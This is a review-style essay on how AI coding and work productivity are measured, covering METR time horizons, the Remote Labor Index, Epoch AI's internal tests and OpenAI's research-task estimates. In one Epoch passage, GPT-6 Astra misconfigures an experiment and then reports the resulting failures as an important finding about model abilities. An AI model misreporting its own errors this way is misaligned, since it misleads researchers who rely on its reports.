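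A count of finished tasks also leaves out work that AI creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, describes records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The records have no comparison group, so they can't show that AI caused the increases. A large percentage rise in bugs may also matter little if bugs were rare to begin with.

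*Vibe Coding* cites a 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. This figure doesn't measure time saved, and Google benefits from a high one because it sells AI coding tools.

Surveys give the largest estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work, and the median answer was that it made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was worded. Value can rise less than speed because people take on tasks that AI makes faster but that matter less. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that adds little to the project.

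Working three times as fast would cut the time a task takes by 67%, compared with reductions of 4% and 18% in METR's second trial. The two studies covered different people and work, and the trial probably understates the saving. But there are also signs that the survey answers are too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

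### Measuring ability by task length

METR's time horizon measures what agents can do alone, using the time that people need for the same tasks as a scale of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

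P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. These two points are enough to work out the curve. For success to be 80% at 25 minutes, (25/137)^b must equal 0.25, which makes b about 0.81. The curve then gives these predictions:

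| Time a person needs | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% prediction is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

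Programs score most of the work, but people review any attempt that may have cheated, and they can change its score. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people assess the whole result. But the contractors know less about a task's background than an employee would, so a two-hour task in METR's set might take an employee less time.

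### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR (2026) described the expanded task set as nearly saturated in its February progress report, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few failures left, choices in the analysis affect the results more. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

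Two outside analyses support the upward trend more than the exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every recalculation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. A two-hour horizon might really be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

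Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that tasks longer than 30 minutes got steadily harder. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it takes to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

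In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

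Tasks of that length are expensive to calibrate. Having three people attempt a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of paid work, and some attempts may fail. METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks that lack reliable human times, so a time horizon can depend partly on opinions about how long the work should take.

The update also included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR to use, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither is a coding task, but programmers also have to decide what is worth building.

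### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. The projects include software, architecture, data analysis and video production, so the score does not measure coding alone. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. An agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

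When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for that model at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points, so a lead of 20 points is too large to be luck. But Fable 5.2 may not lead by as much in programming, because the previous version, Fable 5.1, had trailed both of those models by more than 15 points on the coding tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE.

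The 2.5% is a share of projects, although Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs* describes it as a share of the work. The projects total more than 6,000 hours and $140,000, and average over 25 hours and $580 each, more than twice the median. A few large projects therefore account for much of the money. If agents succeed mainly on small projects, Fable 5.2 could complete 41.3% of the projects while earning a much smaller share of the fees.

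The index is easy to relate to work because it uses real projects with real prices, but it is slow to repeat because people grade the results. A model judge would be cheaper but could add its own biases. Freelance work also comes with a brief that a stranger can follow, unlike most employees' tasks.

### Organisations testing agents on their own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly. In November 2026, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The two models in the title led the organisation's index of benchmark results.

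In the previous round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each task with no help.

Epoch AI graded AI models' work with the rubrics it would apply to a person's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automation, because every submission would have needed revision or been rejected.

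In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A check for working code and a completed report could have missed this mistake, which would have badly misled a researcher who relied on the report.

The test also becomes harder as models improve. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks have equal weight, counting the chart as a full success would raise the leaders' average from 65% to about 68%. More importantly, "none met the standard" applies only to the tasks still in the test, not to all the work the staff do.

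Eleven tasks at one organisation are also too few to compare closely matched models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Fable 5.1 a higher index score on software benchmarks than GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164. The two models' tie on Epoch AI's tasks neither confirms nor contradicts that difference. Epoch AI does not sell models, but its staff have a personal interest in how hard their jobs are to automate.

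OpenAI has published figures from much larger-scale use. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46% in October, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

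These are real tasks whose results OpenAI's researchers needed, but nobody assigned them at random. As researchers learn what agents do well, they may hand over more of those tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. For example, if monitoring grew from 30% to 50% of the tasks and the rest were serving code, overall success would rise from 41% to 52% with each type's success rate still at its October level. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder work, in which case the doubling understates the improvement.

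OpenAI produced the estimate for its own models and staff, and it benefits if customers believe its agents can do research. It also reported that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. An organisation that spends less should not expect the same success rate.

### Comparison with benchmark trends

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Who or what decides success |
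|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, top score and later GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9% (August 2025) | 96.2% (2026) | Hidden tests |
| METR's time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) | Mostly automatic checks |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Human evaluators |
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | OpenAI |
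| METR's trials, change in time with AI allowed | 19% more (early 2025) | 4% to 18% less (from August 2025) | The developer and the project |

All five measures improved, so it is very unlikely that the rise in benchmark scores comes only from contamination or lax tests. The measures in the last three rows don't use hidden tests, and a model can't have memorized the answer to a new research task.

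The sizes of the gains are harder to compare, because a score that starts at 75% has little room to rise. Comparing odds, the number of successes per failure, reduces this problem. The odds of success rose about 8-fold on Verified and 27-fold on the Remote Labor Index. On OpenAI's tasks they rose about 3-fold in seven months, which would be 7-fold over 13 months at the same pace. The Remote Labor Index figure is rough because it starts from only about six successful projects. Even so, these results don't support the common assumption that progress in real work must be slower than progress on benchmarks.

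The larger disagreement is about the level of ability. If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of 40 hours and its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, it should succeed on about 89% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of about that length. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so a contractor might need much longer than three hours for the same work. But this would explain the whole gap only if a contractor needed about 16 times as long. Unclear instructions and results that no program can check probably account for much of the rest.

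Time savings are smaller still, because someone has to instruct the agent and check its work. Suppose this takes c hours, the task takes T hours by hand, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If a failed attempt is worthless and the person then does the task alone, the share of time saved is

p − c / T

Consider­ing a three-hour task, if instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, an agent with a 10% success rate makes the person about 7% slower. A 23% success rate saves 6% of the person's time, and a 46% success rate saves 29%. A steady rise in ability can therefore turn a slowdown into a large saving within a year, much as METR's two trials suggest. But if instruction and checking take two hours, even the agent with a 46% success rate makes the person 21% slower. Of the measures in the table, only METR's trials include the time developers spend checking AI output,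 and they leave out the time colleagues spend reviewing the finished work.
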